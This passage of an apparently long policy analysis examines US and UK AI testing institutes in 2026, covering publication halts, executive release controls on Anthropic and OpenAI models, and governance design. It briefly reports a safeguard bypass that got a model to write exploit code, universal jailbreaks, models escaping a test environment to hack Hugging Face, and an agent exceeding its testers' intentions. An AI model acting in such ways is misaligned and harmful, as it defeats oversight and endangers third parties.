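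NIST changed the consortium again at the end of May, giving it a new name and telling The National (2026) and other outlets that it would now concentrate on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on measurement and evaluation. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST also restarted a chemical and biological security group from the earlier consortium, so the new mission still includes some work on catastrophic risks.

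### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the president's executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's summary of the story names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. He could pause the reports even though he worked in the White House and the institute belonged to the Commerce Department.

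The Journal connected the order with a growing fear that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. This is a good reason to withhold some findings, because a detailed public account of a way round a model's safeguards could help attackers before the developer has fixed the problem. It is a weaker reason to withhold every report, because the institute could publish a model's overall results and leave out the methods. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, gave the Journal a more general answer, calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials said the executive order had given a new group the work that the institute was already doing. National security concerns and a dispute over who should do this work could both have played a part.

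The first formal objection came from a Republican senator, Ted Budd. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and asked it to let the institute's research be published "to the extent possible". His argument was more about competition with China than about safety. The institute had publicly reported how Chinese models compared with American ones and had warned businesses about weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He added that open findings also help private researchers build better tests. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick only a copy, which suggests he knew that Cairncross and Kratsios now made the decisions.

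The halt was incomplete. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June. The institute finished a 21-page report on it three weeks later, and NIST (2026) released the report on 17 July. The report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) when it was released, and that its overall ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Later in July, the US and UK institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. They found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" during their tests.

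The institute has also kept issuing guidance. Recent notices from NIST include advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models, and a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do a task they could not otherwise do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Both notices use the institute's newest name, so they date from the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press's statement in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

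Both July assessments concern Chinese models. Officials may allow the institute to publish findings about foreign developers but not American ones, although no such rule appears in the reports of the June order. The evaluations Budd cited from before the order were also of Chinese models, so the order may have changed the institute's public output less than the headlines implied. If the administration does draw this line, the public would learn about the dangers of foreign models but not of the domestic ones that an American approver would mostly deal with, a slanted picture that a complete ban would avoid.

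### Fall's departure and the questions from Congress

Fall resigned in July, three months after he took the job. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and Axios' *Scoop* quotes an unnamed Commerce official saying the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". Raman, who had been head of NIST for three weeks, became the institute's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks".

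Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His letter is inconsistent about Fall's departure. Khanna first writes that Fall resigned and later, in a question to Lutnick, that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The evidence for a resignation is better, because the Commerce Department confirmed it and the Associated Press reported it. Khanna's footnote to the question cites sources including a June Wall Street Journal story and a Transformer article that describes Fall as still leading the institute, and neither could have reported his removal. But officials sometimes resign because they are told to, so the public record doesn't show whether Fall wanted to leave. He joined CSIS as a vice president in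 October (CSIS, 2026).

Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the deletion of the testing agreements from the website and the block on model reports. He also asked how the department would respond to the weaknesses in Kimi K3, and how it would deal with powerful Chinese models while the institute had no permanent head. Finally, he asked about propaganda, citing reports that the institute had dropped material on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points from its latest evaluations. The administration's action plan of July 2025 had told the institute to study this question and publish the results "as appropriate". If the reports were correct, the restrictions on publishing had begun to interfere with the administration's own instructions.

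He requested answers by 1 September, but neither he nor Budd could do much to compel them. A single senator or the senior member of a committee's minority can write a letter, but the institute had no statutory duty to publish, so they could not accuse the administration of breaching one.

### Another name and a closer tie to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The order covers websites, reports, letters and other "non-statutory documents", and defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By mid-October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for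 Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

This renaming changed far less than the one in 2025. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are nearly word for word those that Lutnick announced, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few references to NIST's computing laboratory removed. But it does show how lacking a statute leaves the institute open to change by the administration. The president's order did not apply to terms that Congress had written into law, but the institute's name was not one of them, so the administration could change it without asking Congress.

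The next change was to the reporting line. Under the administration's October plan, the three senior officials moving to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, a White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. This argument has some merit, because during the disputes over model releases that summer, the people with the test results often had little influence on the people making the decision. Moving the testers closer could let presidents and their advisers hear the evidence sooner.

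The White House was also building up its own AI staff. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. This gave the institute new superiors while it still had no permanent director.

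ABC News said on 8 November, citing two former government officials, that staff were informally reporting to a White House office. The former officials did not say that anyone had changed jobs, so this may be a milder version of the October plan or a step towards it. The informality also makes the arrangement harder to judge. A formal transfer would normally leave a document stating who supervises whom, which Congress could request. A request to keep the White House informed might leave nothing in writing, and the staff would have to guess how far they could disagree with the people they now reported to.

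The institute still had no director in November, sixteen weeks after the Commerce Department had promised an appointment within weeks. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute, but pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his scientific advisers.

### Prominence and money

Some people quoted by ABC News think that closeness to the president could help the institute by giving it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The institute needs more money. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, whereas Transformer says it has about $15 million in 2026. The two figures are probably compatible, because Transformer counts the same $10 million from Congress and adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.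 The Associated Press says the UK institute has about eight times as much money and Transformer says almost six times, but both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The loan would make up a third of the institute's money in 2026 and runs out after two years, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with anyone who might help replace that money. Money that came because the president took an interest in the institute could also disappear if he lost interest or the institute told him something unwelcome. The loan might still be worth accepting for a testing laboratory, because better equipment improves the tests whoever pays for it, but the arrangement would be much worse for a body that approves safety protocols.

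The institute's testing seems to have held up. According to Transformer, in July it still employed some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The Associated Press mentions departures since then without saying how many. One discouraging sign is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their main models of mid-2026 list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. The US testers may have found fewer, as one would expect with less than a third of the staff, or they may have reported their findings privately.

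The administration is known to have controlled who led the institute, what its purpose was and which of its findings the public could read. None of these accounts describes an official altering a test result, but critics fear that this could happen, and the new reporting line makes it easier.

### Which protections might have held

The administration greatly changed the institute with very little effort. None of its steps required a vote, a public consultation or a written justification. By 2026 it had already renamed the institute and remade it to its own design, yet it kept intervening, so hostility to a body that Biden had created can't fully explain its actions.

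A statute would have blocked some of this. If Congress had written the institute's mission into law, Lutnick could not have changed it by press release. If the law had also required the institute to publish its assessments, Budd and Khanna could have cited that duty instead of only making a request. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a statute would do less to protect a director like Burns from removal, although on a commission the other members would stay and could continue the work.

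National security would have been the hardest problem for any design. Under the June executive order, as Budd points out in the letter, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers. An independent commission that relied on those assessments would need the agency's permission to explain its own decisions. Congress could give the commission its own testers, but the executive branch might still classify what they found. A duty to publish would be much weaker if the president's appointees could suspend it by declaring a subject secret.

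The institute's history is much weaker evidence of how a commission with the power to approve would have fared. Nobody needed the institute's permission for anything, so no company could have secured a release date by having the institute's director replaced. An approver would face more pressure because much more money would depend on each decision. It would also have defenders that the institute lacked, since a developer that had spent heavily to meet its standards would object if a rival were approved without meeting them. The history of an office that could only test and advise cannot show whether the extra pressure or the extra defenders would matter more.

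## Model release decisions by the US executive in 2026

The US institute could test a model but could not keep it off the market. In June 2026, however, Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two new models worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its own new model at the White House's request. These decisions are the closest the United States has come to approval of frontier AI under direct executive control, although officials judged particular models rather than a safety protocol, and no statute set out how they should do so.

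### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). After consulting other officials, the director decides how capable at cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether their model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early. News reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release, but officials could have the model for two months before the public does if those partners have it for a month.

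The length was a compromise. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House had invited top AI executives to see the president sign a nearly identical draft in late May, then abruptly postponed the event, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

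The order's disclaimer of licensing, in section 3(c), limits only what officials may do under that section. They keep every power that other laws give them. The order gave Lutnick only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, but ten days later he acted under export control law.

### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers helped Anthropic probe Fable's safeguards.

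Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts of what happened next differ. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work.

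Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Under its terms, Anthropic needed a Commerce Department licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own employees in the United States. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

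Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in private, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed this letter either. He said that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

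### How the government lifted the controls

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations, but he kept the restrictions on Fable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to general use the next day, 19 days after the directive. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

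DW reported that Anthropic also promised Lutnick it would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes staff to work on "shared government priorities" and computing power for government testing and research. These commitments are all plausibly linked to security, and Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But they go well beyond repairing one fault, and they show how much an official can obtain from a developer whose product is off the market. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls without defining when he would use it. Anthropic therefore has a reason to agree to his next request.

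The US institute's part in the decision is hard to establish. Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its evaluations had little influence. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the institute's job. Anthropic says the institute's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. However, Anthropic is an interested party, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. The institute could have settled the matter by publishing its results, but the administration had told it to stop publishing such reports.

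### Which companies could reach the deciding officials

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that the contact for Amazon's warning was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

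Amazon develops its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown and is unlikely to have been plotting against a rival. It is more troubling that a company could take a technical finding to a cabinet secretary, and that the developer then received an order without specific details of the problem.

Political officials also helped end the shutdown. Transformer reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Axios reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

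Other executives had access too. OpenAI's Sam Altman held meetings at the White House in early June and spoke to Lutnick two days before the company's launch. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, met Lutnick and Trump the week before officials briefed companies on the new review framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the briefings.

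The framework excludes open models, which Huang champions. No evidence shows that his meetings caused the exclusion, and an administration worried about Chinese open models might have excluded them anyway. Anthropic also had access to the government, since it says it had worked with several agencies for ten weeks on the approach in the June order. Smaller developers probably had the least access, since they had no representatives at the meetings.

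### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June the two White House offices that Cairncross and Kratsios run, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

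OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved the companies, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default but accepted it as the best route to a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

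No official had legally compelled OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare. He argues more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created such a system but the steps together amount to one. Lee (2026) had reached the same conclusion by 29 June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The description seems right for the largest developers of closed models, which show the government a model, wait for its consent, and know it can shut them down if they refuse.

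On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review of public launches would not normally cover a developer's internal tests, although approval of its safety protocol could.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Various officials conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,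 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published. Smaller developers have to guess at rules that large firms can design their launches around.

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text in August and later sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it agreed to narrow its request, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that in the refusal, dated 30 October, officials said they had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, including the seven-page framework itself.

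They cited exemptions for classified information, information that other statutes protect, and privileged communications within the government. The last exemption is hard to reconcile with briefing half a dozen companies on the framework, though the companies may not have seen the same text.

Secrecy leaves basic questions unanswered. Conner asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The UK institute tested Fable before its release, but a ban on sharing could prevent such tests of American models. Semafor suggests, more charitably, that the government has little to hide because its tests are still immature. That would explain the reluctance to publish, but it would also be a reason to doubt decisions based on the tests.

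### What direct control offers

Lutnick acted three days after the launch and reversed himself within three weeks. A commission that had to consult the public before making a rule would have taken months, which could have been disastrous if the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed. But Lutnick needed to act so quickly partly because nobody had been required to decide earlier. Government testers had examined Fable before its launch, and an approver would have had to rule on it before Anthropic made it available to hundreds of millions of people.

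The need to use secret intelligence is a better argument for executive control. Officials may be unable to disclose that a foreign intelligence service is trying to obtain a model, or that a particular weakness would expose a power grid. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, wants independent auditors to do the routine testing but thinks it would be imprudent to give national security reviews to outsiders. The America First Policy Institute welcomes the June order because early access helps the government protect critical infrastructure. According to an essay in Lawfare, export controls on a model of this kind could be justifiable, though it is doubtful that they preserve a lead over China. A commission whose members had security clearances could receive the same intelligence, but the agencies would still control what it saw.

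Direct control should also make it clear whom to blame. Lutnick, who answers to an elected president, signed the letter, but according to Transformer he may have been one of the less influential people in the struggle over the decision. Kagan's case for presidential control depends on the president exercising it in public. Here voters could see who signed the order, but not who had persuaded Lutnick or with what evidence.

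### Standards, reasons and equal treatment

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This suggests four tests: a published standard, stated reasons, equal treatment of rivals and a way to appeal.

Officials published no standard for either model. The NSA director's later benchmarks are classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well on them, but the government could still publish a general description of the abilities that trigger a review. Executive control does not prevent this, and Congress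 could require a cabinet secretary to publish one.

The administration also gave little explanation for its decisions. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the bypass. When Lutnick ended the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and to ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not learn from either phrase what to avoid. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions two other explanations, a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission and a belief that the order continued the company's quarrel with the Pentagon.

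The evidence on whether the government treated AI developers equally is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although, according to Anthropic, it could find the same vulnerabilities. The government might answer that Fable had all of Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, so a small gap in those safeguards mattered more. In mid-June, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the action against Anthropic.

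The request to OpenAI less than two weeks later weakens the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic. The administration still treated OpenAI much more gently, with a request and a staggered launch instead of an order backed by criminal penalties. If Sacks is right that Anthropic first refused a request, that refusal explains part of the difference.

### Appeal and the courts

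In practice, Anthropic's route of appeal was to negotiate with the officials who had issued the order, though it might have had a good legal case. Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which analyses the published text, is more doubtful. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights or code, and the export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict foreigners of every nationality. The department could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers.

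A court challenge to these decisions would face obstacles. Congress has exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so the main remaining claims are that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had agreed to a request. The June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

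Courts had more effect in the Pentagon dispute. In February, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for foreign entities. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Wilf-Townsend reports that a federal court blocked these measures, although the administration has continued to fight for the designation.

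The injunction shows that judges will restrain a punitive decision with a weak legal basis. But it covered only the powers Hegseth had used, and Lutnick acted under a different law. His controls also ended within 19 days, and a developer losing sales every day may accept an official's conditions rather than wait for a judge to rule on them.

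## The UK institute and statutory regulators in Britain and the European Union

The UK institute has almost as little legal protection as its US counterpart. It belongs to a government department, no act of Parliament sets out its duties, and ministers can change its name, its leaders or its place in government without a vote. They have done all three since the start of 2025. Yet the institute has kept publishing uncomfortable findings, and in November 2026 the prime minister quoted its warnings in Parliament. The two bodies have had very different experiences despite their similar legal positions, which suggests that something other than the law protected the British one.

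### A testing body inside government

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, around the time of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its staff test frontier models, work with developers on safeguards before release, and supply evidence for government policy. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), by the minister for AI, calls this evidence "independent". It is independent of the developers, but the institute's staff are civil servants who work for the government of the day.

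The institute has always depended on the companies' goodwill. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed to such tests at the summit, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. Access seems to have improved since then, but its legal basis has not. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator". A developer can still withhold a new model or keep quiet about an incident. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do.

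Ministers also decide which part of government the institute belongs to. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science and technology department within days. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the institute would belong to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

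The move took the institute out of a department whose job included promoting the technology industry, and responsibility for AI investment and growth went to the business department. But the separation is incomplete, because Narayan serves in both places and the prime minister's office also houses a new AI Taskforce meant to find opportunities for growth. The institute now works much closer to the prime minister, just as the White House has brought the US institute closer to itself. Britain announced the change in a public document issued on the day, whereas the public learned of the American change through leaks.

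A closer tie to the centre of government affects what the institute's leaders can say in public. In October they answered MPs' questions on the same panel as senior government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). By convention, civil servants give evidence to Parliament on behalf of their ministers. A director who thought the government's policy reckless would have to tell the prime minister so in private.

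### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, seven months after Labour took office. He announced the change at a security conference in Munich, three days after the AI summit in Paris. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* linked the new name to the refusal by Britain and the United States to sign the summit's declaration on open and ethical AI.

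Kyle added a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, and stressed closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle (2025) also told the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from every country, whether open or closed. The instruction was sensible, but a minister with that power could also tell the institute to test fewer models.

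Kyle ruled out any focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other parts of his department were dealing with. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), he said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff "have always focussed on".

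This was not quite true. When Sunak's government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to examine all the risks of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of the technology. Kyle dropped the social harms but kept the risk of losing control, and told the committee's chair that the government could not ignore risks from "the models themselves". Four months later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick left such risks off his list for the US institute, so the two renamings differed in substance even though both removed the word "safety".

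The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Kyle's department and Anthropic would work together on using AI in public services and scientific research. The department hoped to sign similar agreements with other developers to speed up economic growth. A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated the agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the same press release to keep working with the institute.

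Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw a danger in combining defence work with commercial partnerships. She warned that superficial checks carried out in the name of security might give AI systems a "clean chit" before they were ready for military use. She argued that proper evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships".

Her objection applies more strongly to a body that approves models than to one that tests them. No published account describes the institute softening a finding to protect the agreement, and Anthropic's safety documents list vulnerabilities that the institute discovered. However, the department wanted Anthropic's help with public services, and the institute needed the company's permission to test its models. If the department had also decided whether Anthropic could release a model, a refusal would have endangered an agreement that the department's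 minister had advertised as a source of growth.

### The work since the renaming

On severe risks, the institute's publications mostly support Kyle's claim of continuity. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks, methods of getting round a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested. The report also covered models' growing ability to copy themselves in simplified tests, which is relevant to loss of control and has little to do with ordinary crime. The government was still seeking partnerships at that time with the companies whose safeguards had failed.

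In May 2026 the institute published tests measuring the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete. Narayan told Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the latest models were well ahead of that trend. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the US institute followed in July.

The institute also reported a failure of its own. During the summer, an AI agent it was testing acted beyond what the testers had intended, in a test environment that the institute had deliberately connected to the internet. The institute stopped all related work, investigated and published its findings. Publishing them is probably better evidence of candour than a critical report on someone else's model, since they embarrassed both the institute and the government that ran it.

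The institute's most prominent warning came in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026 from its director, de Zoete, and its director of research, Burnikell. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI's capabilities could outpace the ability to control it, although they were "highly uncertain" about this. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their judgement that "there is no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

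Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and read its main conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. He was about to make AI safety the leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency, so the warning helped his case. A harder test of the institute's freedom would be if its staff wanted to publish a finding that a British policy was dangerous or that the prime minister was exaggerating.

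Its resources have held up too. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the institute employed over a hundred technical experts in October 2026. It still had far more money than its US counterpart.

The institute's leadership has changed more than its work. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026, under a Labour government, the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI when Sunak was Conservative prime minister. By contrast, Collin Burns's past employment seems to have helped end his time at the US institute after four days.

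Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Her two earlier jobs gave the institute's findings a direct route to the prime minister, which the US institute needed but lacked during the Anthropic shutdown. But the arrangement would suit an approver poorly, because a person who advises a prime minister on AI strategy would find it hard to reject a protocol on which that strategy depended.

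### Why the British institute fared better

The difference in funding between the two institutes doesn't explain much by itself. British ministers set the UK institute's budget and could cut it. A large budget helps the institute hire good testers and produce work that other departments rely on, and those departments may then defend the institute. But the size of the budget is mainly a sign that ministers already wanted a strong institute.

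Civil service customs better explain why the leaders were safer. British departments must recruit most officials on merit, and ministers normally leave decisions about individual officials to senior civil servants. A minister who wanted to remove a new director after four days would have met resistance. But ministers can override these customs, as in September 2022, when Liz Truss's government removed Tom Scholar, the most senior official at the Treasury, within days of taking office.

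Ministers' own interests probably mattered more. Governments of both parties have used the institute to give Britain influence over a technology mostly made elsewhere. Sunak presented it to the world at Bletchley, and Burnham is using its evidence to persuade the G20. In the United States, Trump has little use for an institute that keeps finding new dangers. He has dismissed the need for international rules, and ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

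Political interest can change quickly, though. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute has not yet worked under a prime minister who considers AI safety a distraction.

The companies' nationality may be the most important difference for anyone designing an approver. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The institute's findings of serious weaknesses in models therefore seldom threaten British-owned businesses. The US institute has published assessments of Chinese models while officials restricted its reports on American ones, so both governments may simply be tolerating criticism of foreign firms.

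The advantage would shrink if the institute could refuse approval. British hospitals, banks and software companies would want the blocked model and would immediately lobby ministers. The US government would probably object too, since the US institute's official tasks include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. A refusal could start a trade dispute, whereas British ministers risk little if the institute only tests models, even when it upsets an American company.

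### Proposals for a statute

In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers oversee but do not run from day to day. Three months later he renamed the institute but left its legal position unchanged, and the government never introduced the bill.

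Outside groups disagree about what such a law should do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body that would support outside assessments of developers' safety practices but not regulate. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards.

The Blair institute's version is more likely to preserve developers' present cooperation, because they might be less willing to show unfinished models to a body that could later refuse approval. But it would let developers decide whether to release a model. ControlAI's regulator could stop a release, but the group proposed placing it "under" the science and technology department, which no longer exists. If Parliament had adopted the proposal, the regulator's independence would have depended on how much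 control the department kept over its appointments and budget, and on which minister inherited those powers in 2026.

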